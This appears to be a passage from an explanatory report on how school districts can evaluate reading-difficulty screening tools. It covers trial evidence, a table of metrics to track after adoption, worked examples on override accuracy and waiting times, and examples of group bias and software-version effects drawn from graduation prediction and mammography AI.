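Jung, Robinson and colleagues followed 815 kindergartners for four years in a trial of Chapter One, a program that adapts its reading support as each child's needs change. Those who got it scored 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations higher on state reading tests. In *A Longitudinal Cluster-Randomized Controlled Study on the Accumulating Effects*, children who had individualized reading lessons in first, second and third grade did better than those who had them for only one or two years. If a school stops helping a child as soon as she rises above the cut score, she may lose part of the benefit.

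### What to monitor after adoption

Most districts will never run a trial, but they can keep track of a few figures:

| What to monitor | What to record | When to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of tested children flagged, by school, grade and device | One school or device stands out |
| Overrides | Flags and all-clears that staff reverse, and which side a later check supports | Staff reverse almost nothing, or are often wrong when they do |
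| Time to evaluation | Days since referral, including for children still waiting | The wait grows after the tool arrives |
| Results by group | Flags, missed children and help received, by language, dialect and disability | Children with similar needs get different results |
| Software changes | Old and new scores for the same recordings | Children change category with no new test |

Flag rates vary by chance, especially in small schools. If a tool flags 17 percent of children overall, a school with 100 first graders could easily have from 10 to 24 children flagged. In a district with 2,000 first graders, a rate outside 15 to 19 percent would be unusual and worth investigating.

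An override rate means little unless someone checks whether the overrides were correct. Suppose teachers dismiss 60 of the 260 flags in the worked example. A specialist evaluates a random 30 of those children and finds that six have dyslexia, so about 12 of the 60 probably do. If the teachers had dismissed flags at random, about 18 of the 60 would have had dyslexia. The teachers' judgment was better than chance, but about 12 children with dyslexia would still have missed their extra lessons. The district should also check a sample of the flags that teachers accepted, or it will learn only about flags that were wrongly dismissed.

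A district can understate waiting times by averaging only completed evaluations. If ten children were evaluated after 40 days and another ten have been waiting for 120 days, that average is 40 days. The district should also report how many children are still waiting and for how long.

Comparing how a screening system treats different groups requires data on outcomes as well as flag rates, because the groups' needs may differ. In Wisconsin, among groups of pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, White pupils had an average predicted chance of graduating of about 35 percent, while the average for non-White pupils was closer to 60 percent. Any school that helped pupils with the lowest predictions first would have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues could detect this only by comparing the predictions with whether pupils in each group later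 graduated.

A software update can change a screening system's results even if the children being screened are the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 percent. The two versions performed almost equally on interval cancers. The Swedish trial used the older version, so a clinic that installs the newer one is not using exactly the product that the trial tested.

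If an update to a reading screener removes 40 children from the flagged group and adds 40 others, the overall flag rate stays the same. Scoring the same recordings with both versions would show which children's results changed, and a person could then listen to those 80 children's recordings.
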